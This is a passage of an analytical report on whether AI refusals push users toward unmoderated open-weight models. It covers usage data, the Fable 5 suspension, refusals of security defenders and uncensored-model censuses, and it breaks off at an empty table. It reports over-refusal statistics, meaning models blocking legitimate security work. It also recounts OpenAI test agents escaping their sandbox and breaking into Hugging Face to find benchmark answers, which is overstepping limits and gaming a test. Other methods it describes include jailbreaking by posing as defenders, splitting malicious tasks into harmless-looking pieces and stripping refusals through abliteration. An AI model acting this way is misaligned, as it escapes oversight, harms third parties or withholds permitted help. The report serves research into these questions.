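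The effect also varied by sample, with a refusal by GPT-4o reducing further messages by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample collected for its risky prompts. The people a provider most wants to discourage may therefore be among the hardest to deter, though the samples also differed in other ways.

Someone who abandons a conversation may come back the next day. Kireyev did not measure this, but one of the two sets of logs includes an anonymised internet address for each conversation. Researchers could use these to check whether people who happened to get a refusal returned less often over the next month than people who happened to get an answer. A single refusal may have little lasting effect, so the study might need to follow people through several. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a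 single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. These figures do not prove that the failures caused people to leave, and a bank's customers can usually phone instead.

### What people choose on a routing service

The company OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models through a single account, so it can observe customers moving between models. Once they have an account, customers can switch with almost no effort by selecting another model. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*. Open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025.

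The clearest sign that refusals might drive users away comes from roleplay, a category that includes interactive fiction, games and adult content. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed. Closed models' share of all roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract roleplay users partly by having fewer content filters.

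They could not test this explanation directly, because they had no access to the prompts or replies. Only 15.4% of roleplay tokens fell under adult content. If that proportion also holds for open models, adult roleplay accounts for about 8% of the tokens they process. The remaining roleplay may include violent scenes that closed models refuse, but much of it is probably fiction that any model would write. Open models are also nearly as good as closed ones at fiction and usually cheaper, so people might choose them even if no model refused.

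Price is hard to separate from refusals in these data. Aubakirova and colleagues report that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and conclude that demand responds little to price. But expensive models are often the best, so comparing them with cheap models mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality and could hide a strong preference for paying less. A price cut on a single model would be a better test.

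Open models' share has since grown. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open-weight share at 69.1% of the tokens on models identified in the data as open or closed. Most accounts of the growth mention cost. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that Chinese open-source developers accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's usage by June 2026, and that software developers were replacing expensive models with cheaper ones for easier tasks. Forkast argues that American companies were getting around restrictions on the most advanced domestic models, but also says that the Chinese alternatives cost much less.

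These shares count tokens, not people. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, requests to understand or write code often contained more than 20,000 tokens of input, far more than an ordinary chat message. If a few companies move their automated coding to an open model, that model's share can jump without any refused user leaving. OpenRouter's data also exclude models that people run themselves. The open models it offers run on other companies' servers, and those companies may still apply rules.

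OpenRouter could adapt Kireyev's method to separate the effect of refusals on switching from the effect of price. It would count how many customers sent the same prompt to another model within an hour of a closed model refusing it, then do the same for customers whose near-identical prompt the closed model had answered. Both groups would face the same prices, so price could not explain a difference between them. OpenRouter would need customers' permission to analyse their prompts. Because switching on OpenRouter takes almost no effort, the result would be a rough upper limit on the share of people who would switch if they had to set up an alternative first.

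### A study that could measure displacement

People change models often, with or without refusals. Two of the most loyal groups in OpenRouter's data were people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025. Only about 40% of each group were still active in the fifth month. Some people who had stopped using DeepSeek's models later returned. A study of displacement therefore has to estimate how many people would have switched if the refusal policy had stayed the same.

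The usual method is to find a policy change with a known date that affects one group and not another. Suppose a provider stops writing violent fiction for users in one country but continues in a similar country. Among frequent fiction writers in the first country, the share using an unmoderated model rises from 2.0% to 3.5%. In the second, it rises from 1.8% to 2.6%. The policy's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 percentage points.

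This calculation assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change. Researchers can check whether the trends matched in earlier months. They would also need to check for anything else that happened in only one of the countries at the time, such as a new law or a popular local model.

The study must follow people who make the affected kind of request. If 1% of them would start using an unmoderated model anyway and the new refusals raise this to 2%, a simple comparison needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers instead follow users in general, and only one in twenty makes such requests, the effect shrinks to 0.05 percentage points and the study needs about 640,000 people in each group. Zou's survey was large for its purpose but could not have detected an effect that small.

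A provider can see that an account has become inactive, but cannot tell whether its owner has given up, switched to a rival chatbot or installed a local model. Download counts for open weights do not show why people downloaded them. Researchers could recruit volunteers to share records of the websites and programs they use, and ask them about anything the records miss. Few people planning serious harm are likely to volunteer, so the study would measure casual users better than determined ones.

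Researchers can use regular audits to find policy changes. Dai and colleagues run their tests every two weeks, often enough to date even an unannounced change fairly closely. They found that GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Unannounced changes are useful because people cannot switch in advance. But both of these changes coincided with major news on the same subjects, which could have changed what people asked and how often. They also concern information that a search engine can supply, so few of the people affected would have needed an unmoderated model. A change in the rules for fiction would be a better test.

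Audits can also help find comparison groups. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 12 locations and 13 languages, and found that moderation varied substantially by place. Researchers would have the comparison they need if repeated tests showed refusals changing in one country while staying the same in another. A permanent difference between two countries is not enough, because their users may differ in many other ways.

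The results also depend on whether the change makes a policy stricter or more relaxed. Users who leave when a provider starts refusing something have to go to the trouble of switching. If the provider later stops refusing it, they have already switched and may see little reason to return. A study of a relaxed policy could therefore find few people coming back even if the original refusals had driven many away. It would also need to measure whether fewer new users go on to adopt unmoderated models.

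A provider planning to relax its rules could create a comparison group by first applying the new policy to randomly chosen accounts. Kireyev points out that experiments on refusals are ethically difficult because they mean deliberately answering risky prompts that a model would otherwise refuse. This objection is weaker for mild requests that the provider already plans to allow. Random selection would also make the two groups alike on average, so researchers would not have to assume that two countries were following the same trend.

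### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government almost created this kind of comparison by accident. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic had cut off only foreign nationals, researchers could have compared them with American customers who kept their access. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, which removed the most obvious control group. The company said it had to do this to comply with the order (quoted in Willison, 2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order itself did not require a general shutdown.

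In the week of 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's models handled 20.7% of about 29 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. The following week they handled 17.7% of about 32 trillion, a drop of roughly 0.3 trillion tokens. Over the same period, Z.ai's GLM models went from almost nothing to 4.7%, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Even if all the tokens Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, they would account for less than a quarter of GLM's growth.

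That calculation probably understates the loss. The first week included three days of the suspension, and use of Fable 5 might have kept growing if the model had stayed available. Without a control group, there is no reliable way to estimate how much.

The timing also complicates the measurement. Customers lost Fable 5 within days of its release, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Three open-weight coding models, including GLM-5.2, appeared between 9 and 13 June, and the website kapook reports that two of the releases were already under way when the order arrived. Tunguz observes that usage surges whenever developers try new models, so GLM-5.2 would have attracted traffic even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

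Press reports from the time do not establish the cause either. Fortune (2026) expected the order to encourage companies to adopt open models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that American companies' use of Chinese models surged that month. But the company it gives as an example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, moved in response to rising fees.

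Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a standoff with the government. The return was an imperfect test of whether people who had set up an alternative would keep using it once the original reason had gone, because the restored service was slightly different. RANE (2026) reports that Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. Someone who stayed with an open model in July may have done so because of that change.

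The routing services may still hold useful data. They could compare customers who used Fable 5 before the suspension with customers who had tried other companies' new models just as quickly, and follow both groups through July. This would show how readily people replace a model they have lost completely. It would be weaker evidence about refusals, which withhold a particular answer but leave the rest of the service available.

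## Checking who is refused: the case of security defenders in 2026

Security professionals provide the clearest cases of people leaving a hosted model because it refused them. OpenRouter's data show traffic moving between models but not why, whereas several security teams have published what they asked for, which models refused and what they used instead. Their work was legitimate, which let them speak openly but also limits what their behaviour reveals about dangerous users.

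### Complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic warned at launch that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

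Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three kinds of requests that the company's classifiers block. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find security flaws in a program, because attackers and defenders both make them. The-third kind is requests that Anthropic knows are probably benign. The company calls this band a "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through, and someone who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless answers.

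Blocking many of these requests was therefore not a mistake under Anthropic's own standard. The company expected to frustrate some legitimate users and accepted this in order to release the model widely.

Users soon complained about Fable 5's safeguards. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* relays a complaint from an anonymous Reddit user, who said that Fable 5 passed every question to Opus 4.8 although the work was "just doing software security research". One anonymous post is weak evidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards overly broad. Willison (2026) quotes an account in The Atlantic from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who had read a White House report on Fable 5. She said that the model refused a plain request to review deliberately insecure code for security issues.

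Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A model could meet that average and still be nearly useless for security work. If 4% of sessions involve security, and the classifiers flag all of those and 1% of the rest, the average is still just under 5%. Independent testers found that the share of test prompts sent to Opus 4.8 varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

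These complaints are weak evidence that anyone left, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone three days after its release. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the American government to reverse the order behind the suspension. They argued that the order disarmed defenders while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 filled the gap. A security team that adopted GLM-5.2 in mid-June may have done so because it could no longer use Fable 5. Anthropic said that harmless requests triggered the safeguards more often after Fable 5 returned in July.

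### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

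The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted language models to use it to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed the analysis in hours. It said such work would usually take days.

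Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a longer account on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Fable 5 hands security requests to an Opus model, but this would not have solved the problem because Opus refused too. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, also lists OpenAI's models as unavailable, but Forlini mentions only Anthropic's.

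This is better evidence of displacement than anything in the usage data. The same team tried a hosted model, met a refusal and took the same task to an open-weight model. Neither a price cut nor curiosity about a new release explains that sequence. Hugging Face did mention a second benefit: no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems. Another company might choose GLM-5.2 for that reason alone, but Hugging Face had been willing to send the data to outside providers until they blocked its requests.

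Hugging Face built its business around open models, so it had an interest in telling this story. OpenAI (2026), which has the opposite interest, confirms part of the story, namely that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. Anthropic's description of its classifiers also makes the refusals easy to believe.

In the earlier model's terms, Hugging Face had a very low switching cost and a very good outside option. It already had the hardware and the staff, and GLM-5.2 is close to the leading models at investigating incidents. Few refused users are in that position. Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, points out that most organisations could not have changed models at such short notice. Talos also writes that the change delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure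 and stresses how fast the analysis was.

Hugging Face did not know what had attacked it when it published its disclosure on 16 July. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out the filters it uses in its public products and reduced the models' tendency to refuse.

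OpenAI's technical report, published in August, attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. From 8 July they got out through a flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

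The attackers in this incident had no safeguards because their developer had removed them for a test. Neither an open-weight model nor anyone refused by a hosted model carried out the attack. OpenAI also says in its disclosure that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. The disclosure undermines the popular reading that attackers enjoy unrestricted open models while safeguards hinder defenders, although the claim about defenders is fair.

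Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Others went further, including its chief executive, Clem Delangue. Soni and Singh, reporting for Reuters, quote him as saying that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue had opposed restrictions on open models before the attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely.

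In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) makes the narrower, more defensible point that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models it had already tried. Only people who obeyed such a ban would lose Chinese models as an alternative.

### How often models refuse defenders

One incident cannot show whether refusals of this kind are common. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tried to measure how often they occur. They analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Everyone making a request had permission to defend the system, so any refusal for safety was unnecessary.

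The study covered three models from 2024. A program searched each reply for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to", and other searches sorted the prompts by task and wording.

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| Securing a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
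| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| With a term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

The finding of zero refusals for log analysis seems inconsistent with Hugging Face's experience, since the hosted models refused to read its log. The sorting method explains at least part of the difference. The program put each prompt in the first category that matched, and log analysis came last. A student's question about a log that contained malware would therefore count as malware analysis. This left mainly harmless requests in the log category, whereas Hugging Face's log was full of working attack code.

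The models refused prompts containing attack-related terms at nearly three times the rate of other prompts, but the terms themselves may not be the cause. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict refusals and measured how often each one ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only whether the prompt contained attack-related terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to respond to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, and a defender cannot reliably avoid a refusal by choosing different words.

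Most surprisingly, the models refused students who said they had permission almost twice as often as the rest. A student might say this by mentioning that they were on the blue team, the defending side. People may be more likely to mention permission when a request sounds alarming, and this alone could produce the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore had the prompts rewritten to remove any mention of permission while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

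That test supports a causal effect, but on a small scale. The published rates imply only about one conversation in twenty contained such a statement, so there were around ten fewer refusals. Models can also answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, and the one published example of a rewritten prompt changed other words as well. The highest rate in the study, 50%, is for prompts that contained both an attack-related term and a statement of authorisation, but the other percentages imply there were only about ten of these.

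The overall rate of 12.2% is probably too high. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. Some of the program's search phrases, such as "could be used for", can easily appear in a helpful answer. The 200 replies contained far more refusals than the full set, so the program's error rate on them cannot simply be applied to the full set. The paper's figure also includes evasive or watered-down answers, but *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only.

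Even a much lower rate could be a serious nuisance in an emergency, particularly for automated systems that cannot rephrase a request or call a colleague. Campbell and colleagues also argue that the burden falls mainly on defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards. They did not measure what attackers do or follow the students after a refusal, although Campbell writes that "real defenders quietly work around the tools". The study shows that models refused legitimate users in 2024, but not how many of those users went to another model.

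### Other teams that switched

After the Hugging Face incident, other people described similar experiences. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and his colleagues wanted a security review of OpenWorker, their open-source software for office tasks. Ng (2026), in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol mapped possible lines of attack but stopped there, and that Fable 5 tried to hand the work over to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

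Ng's team could have accepted the weaker model but did not. A provider that hands a request to a weaker model keeps the user only if that model is at least as useful as what the user can get elsewhere, and by the summer of 2026 an open-weight model could compete with the weaker model. However, Ng is not neutral, since he campaigns for open models and his letter also promotes OpenWorker, which his team used to run them.

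The largest reported switch was among people who protect Bitcoin software. From 30 July, thieves exploited a flaw in Coldcard hardware wallets, devices that store the keys to a person's bitcoin, and stole well over $100 million. In response, volunteers used AI to search other Bitcoin projects for flaws. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns* reports that by 8 August they had scanned 501 projects and recorded 7,958 findings, 1,280 of which they rated high or critical. Most of their spending on computing went to Chinese open-weight models, mainly Kimi K3.

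Several participants blamed refusals. Rob Hamilton, who runs the Bitcoin insurance company AnchorWatch, had passed OpenAI's identity checks and joined its programme for security researchers. He said OpenAI still blocked him from further work on code whose flaws he had already reported to the code's developers. Days later he got access to a special security model and was blocked again within 19 minutes. Francis Pouliot, the founder of the exchange Bull Bitcoin, said a Chinese model had found a flaw that would let a thief take money, and had helped to fix it. The American models he paid for then refused to check the fix.

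These are anecdotes, many of them from open-source developers whose companies would benefit from easier access to the strongest models. The magazine took their side. Refusals may also have mattered less than price, since scanning 501 projects takes a lot of computing and a donor, OpenSats, paid for most of it.

An open letter of 10 August gives some reason to take the complaint about refusals seriously. More than 70 organisations asked the leading laboratories to let qualified defenders use their security models, and described the open-weight alternatives as less capable. That description seems at odds with the magazine's headline, but it suggests the signatories would have preferred the hosted models if those had answered their requests.

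| Who switched | What they were doing | What they switched to | Interest in open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Investigating a break-in | GLM-5.2 on its own machines | Its business depends on them |
| Ng's team | Reviewing its own code | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | Campaigns for them and develops software that runs them |
| Bitcoin researchers | Searching for flaws in Bitcoin software | Mainly Kimi K3 | Many develop open-source software |

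Some users stayed after a refusal. Fable 5 refused to edit Schneier's essay about the incident and to proofread an article by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Both requests went to a less capable model. Both men criticised the restriction, but neither reported taking the work to an open model. Editing prose is easier than finding flaws in code, so the weaker model may have been good enough.

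Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the time that security workers lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate work. It advises companies to record how often their models refuse. It also describes a program that detects refusals and automatically sends the refused prompts to an unrestricted model that the company controls.

With such a system, a company has to set up the other model only once, and each later refusal sends the request there automatically. Hosted models would keep the ordinary work, so their usage figures would hardly change, but the company's own records would show which requests had moved. If several companies shared those records, researchers could measure how much security work each refusal policy displaces and test whether less goes elsewhere when a provider relaxes its rules. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 would allow such a test, since it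 passes security requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

The cases published so far show that, after a refusal, some professionals switch to capable Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on hardware of their choice. These cases cannot show how often this happens, because teams that did the work by hand, accepted the weaker model or tried another provider had less reason to publish.

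They also do not show that dangerous use followed. These people wanted to investigate an attack or repair software, and they used the open models for the same purposes. In the example with 1,000 users, they would be among the 900 who have no interest in a severe answer. Refusing them hindered their work and may have left some flaws unrepaired for longer, but it did not cause a severe act. Talos says that state-sponsored hackers moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, but gives no source. Even if that is true, a ban for hacking differs from a refusal of a mild request.

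The defenders' move could still help dangerous users indirectly. Soni and Singh report that Hugging Face's endorsement added to GLM-5.2's momentum. If respected security teams publish tools and instructions for running open models, other people will find it easier to start using those models, whatever their intentions. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, and the models were already spreading quickly for other reasons.

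### Attackers who pose as defenders

The laboratories reply that they often cannot tell who is asking. Anthropic gave this reason when it launched Fable 5, saying that a request useful to a security professional could be dangerous if a malicious person could also make it. Soni and Singh report that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence, and that this has made AI companies wary of relaxing their safeguards.

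Soni and Singh do not name a breach, but Anthropic had described one in November 2025. Hackers whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state told Claude that they worked for a real security company and were testing its clients' defences. They used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

Such deception makes the result on authorisation less perverse than it first appears. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people who make a certain kind of request are attackers, and that every attacker claims permission. If only 6% of the 98 defenders do the same, about six defenders and two attackers make the claim. The claim therefore raises the probability that someone is an attacker from 2% to about 25%. With these numbers, it is sensible for a model to become more suspicious after such a claim, even though about three in four of the people it suspects are honest.

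The numbers are invented, and the suspicion has a drawback. Defenders who learn that honesty leads to refusals will stop mentioning that they have permission, while attackers can try several stories until one works. A typed claim is weak evidence for or against a user because anyone can type one. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity, is harder to fake. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users after the attack. Hamilton's experience suggests that joining such a programme does not help much if the filters still treat verified users like unverified ones.

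The hackers in Anthropic's case also had little reason to leave Claude. By posing as defenders, they got useful work from a leading hosted model that was probably better than any open-weight model they could have run at the time. But Anthropic could see their activity, and it detected the campaign, closed their accounts and warned the organisations they had attacked. If Claude had refused them from the start, that might have prevented the break-ins, or the hackers might have switched to a model that nobody was monitoring.

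## Finding out whether dangerous use gathers on unmoderated models

Thousands of uncensored models are available online, but their number does not measure what people do with them. It therefore cannot establish that refused users go on to do something worse where nobody is watching. Even proof that criminals use these models would not establish that they turned to them because of a refusal.

### How many uncensored models there are

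To count original uncensored models, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted. It rejected about 30% as irrelevant and classed most of the rest as either originals (3,471) or compressed copies (8,164). Nobody checked its decisions against a human's, so the error rate is unknown.

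Before November 2025, people uploaded about 89 new uncensored models a month. Then a free program called Heretic reduced the work of removing refusals to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face now lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is only one method of uncensoring, but the figure probably includes repackaged copies, so it doesn't contradict the lower count of originals.

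*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), an earlier census, found 8,608 collections of altered models on the same site by September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these may be models that someone adapted for fiction without trying to remove refusals. People had downloaded them 43.1 million times in total, compared with 38.4 million times for one ordinary small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

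Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. They overcount people who rent a new machine each week and download the model each time, and they miss people who use a copy on a company's server. The number of models is an even poorer guide, because when uncensoring takes one command, a hobbyist can upload a dozen versions that nobody uses.

The census does establish that uncensoring works. Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. Small altered models sometimes complied as readily as much larger ones. A person who reaches an uncensored model will therefore meet little of the second barrier that stopped the casual users in the 1,000-user example.

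### What people build with them

Nobody can watch what people type into a model on their own machine, but some people publish the programs they build around these models. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model or recommend one. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

The definition of "malicious" covered programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and content that specifically exploits the absence of guardrails. An application for erotic fiction could arguably count as malicious under the last criterion. The other 1,232 applications were labelled "ambiguous", a category for programs with both legitimate and harmful uses. There was no category for harmless programs, so the study cannot show how many there were.

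The breakdown by function is less alarming. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Another 92 applications, or about 6%, were for erotic role-play or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators. Some of the 257 security tools may belong to defenders like those who turned to open-weight models in 2026. Most of the applications also seem to have few users, since they averaged about seven stars each on GitHub, where users can star projects they like.

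10a Labs also had nothing to compare the 25% with, because it looked only for applications that use uncensored models. It could not say whether malicious programs are rarer among applications that use hosted models. Suppose someone classified 100,000 applications built on hosted models in the same way and found that 5% were malicious. Dangerous use would then be concentrated on uncensored models in the sense that the rate there was five times as high, but most of the malicious programs would use hosted models, 5,000 compared with 411.

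The timing of the growth suggests that convenience matters a lot. People published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before Heretic made uncensored models more plentiful. It coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that installs and runs a local model with one command, and 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions. This fits the idea that people switch when switching gets easier. 10a Labs did not look at whether hosted models had become stricter over the same period, so the growth is not evidence either way about the effect of refusals.

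### What models would tell a terrorist

Terrorism is one of the few fields where testers have compared open and closed models on severe requests. In its pilot benchmark, published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers. The testers framed each request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's question.

Models complied with 17% of the requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the same user claimed to be doing research. Overall, they refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about subjects such as avoiding detection.

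Open-weight models were not consistently less safe than closed ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, gave the safest answers, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The two uncensored models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot covered only four closed models and 26 of a planned 152 types of misuse, too few for a fine comparison. But its results suggest that a developer's safety training matters more than whether the weights are public, at least until somebody removes that training.

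The benchmark measures how models respond, so it can't show which models terrorists use. If anything, its results weaken the case that terrorists need uncensored models, because someone who can get an answer from an ordinary model by claiming to be a researcher may never look for an uncensored one. Someone who is refused may also get an answer from another hosted chatbot. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which eight of ten leading chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude refused more often than it helped. Someone whom Claude refused could therefore have tried Perplexity within a minute, without installing anything.

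Real cases would be better evidence than tests. Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the totals do not separate hosted tools from local ones. The evidence for local use is mostly anecdotal. For example, Michigan Public reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI.

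### Offenders who stay on hosted models

Threat reports from the large providers show that many offenders use hosted models despite the monitoring. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them had used Claude to write malware. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher on Anthropic's scale rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

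Guru and colleagues chose those 832 accounts because they knew the activity in enough detail to classify it, so the accounts are not a random sample even of Anthropic's bans. A hacker who left as soon as Claude refused the first attempt would have given them nothing to classify. The sample therefore over-represents people who stayed and got help.

Some offenders go to great lengths to use the best hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a paid model. One political hacker ran a campaign against European parties and media for a month entirely on stolen keys. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group failed, but it probably wouldn't have tried if it had thought a free open-weight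 model would do as well. These offenders evidently value the extra capability of hosted models, which AISI put four to seven months ahead of open-weight models for computer attacks.

A stolen key also gives its user some of the cover that a local model would. The provider can still see the requests, but they appear to come from the customer who owns the key, so someone can use a hosted model without being accountable to its provider.

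Some people keep using a monitored model even when they have good alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts attacking American technology policy. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the groups had to disguise their location. Chinese open-weight models could surely have written such short comments, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why the groups did not use them. They may have used ChatGPT out of habit, or because they expected nothing worse than losing an account and so had little to fear from monitoring.

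### Offenders who use several models

Many offenders depart from the model of a refused user's choice, in which the user switches once and then gets everything from the new AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding offenders who appeared to use more than one model. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. One group of Chinese-language accounts, for example, used ChatGPT to work out how to automate fraudulent emails, and wanted to run the automation on DeepSeek.

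Such cases do not always involve an unmoderated model. The Chinese-language group may have meant DeepSeek's hosted service, and Axios reports that OpenAI had banned an offender whom Anthropic later caught, which suggests that this person used two monitored services.

Other cases clearly involve local models. A consultant who apparently worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, enough to cover nearly everyone in the country with a phone. The finished system uses a model on the service's own machines to write reports on individuals. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban stopped only further development. Refusals probably had little to do with the choice of a local model, since an intelligence service has obvious reasons to keep its data in-house.

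This division of labour complicates the case for graded refusals, because the example with 1,000 users assumed that mild answers do not help anyone commit severe acts, and sometimes they do. Claude refused an Iranian user's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but it was much less consistent about refusing when the user broke the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers wrote basic ransomware with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that would have refused the original request. An offender who can combine models this way benefits from a hosted model that answers every request that looks harmless.

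The effect is probably strongest in programming, where a dangerous project consists largely of ordinary parts. Help with an erotic story seems unlikely to contribute to a weapon. A provider could therefore relax its rules for fiction without much concern about this problem, but would need to be more careful with code.

### What offenders did after a refusal or a ban

The threat reports describe a few cases in enough detail to show what somebody did next.

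| User | What the provider blocked | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
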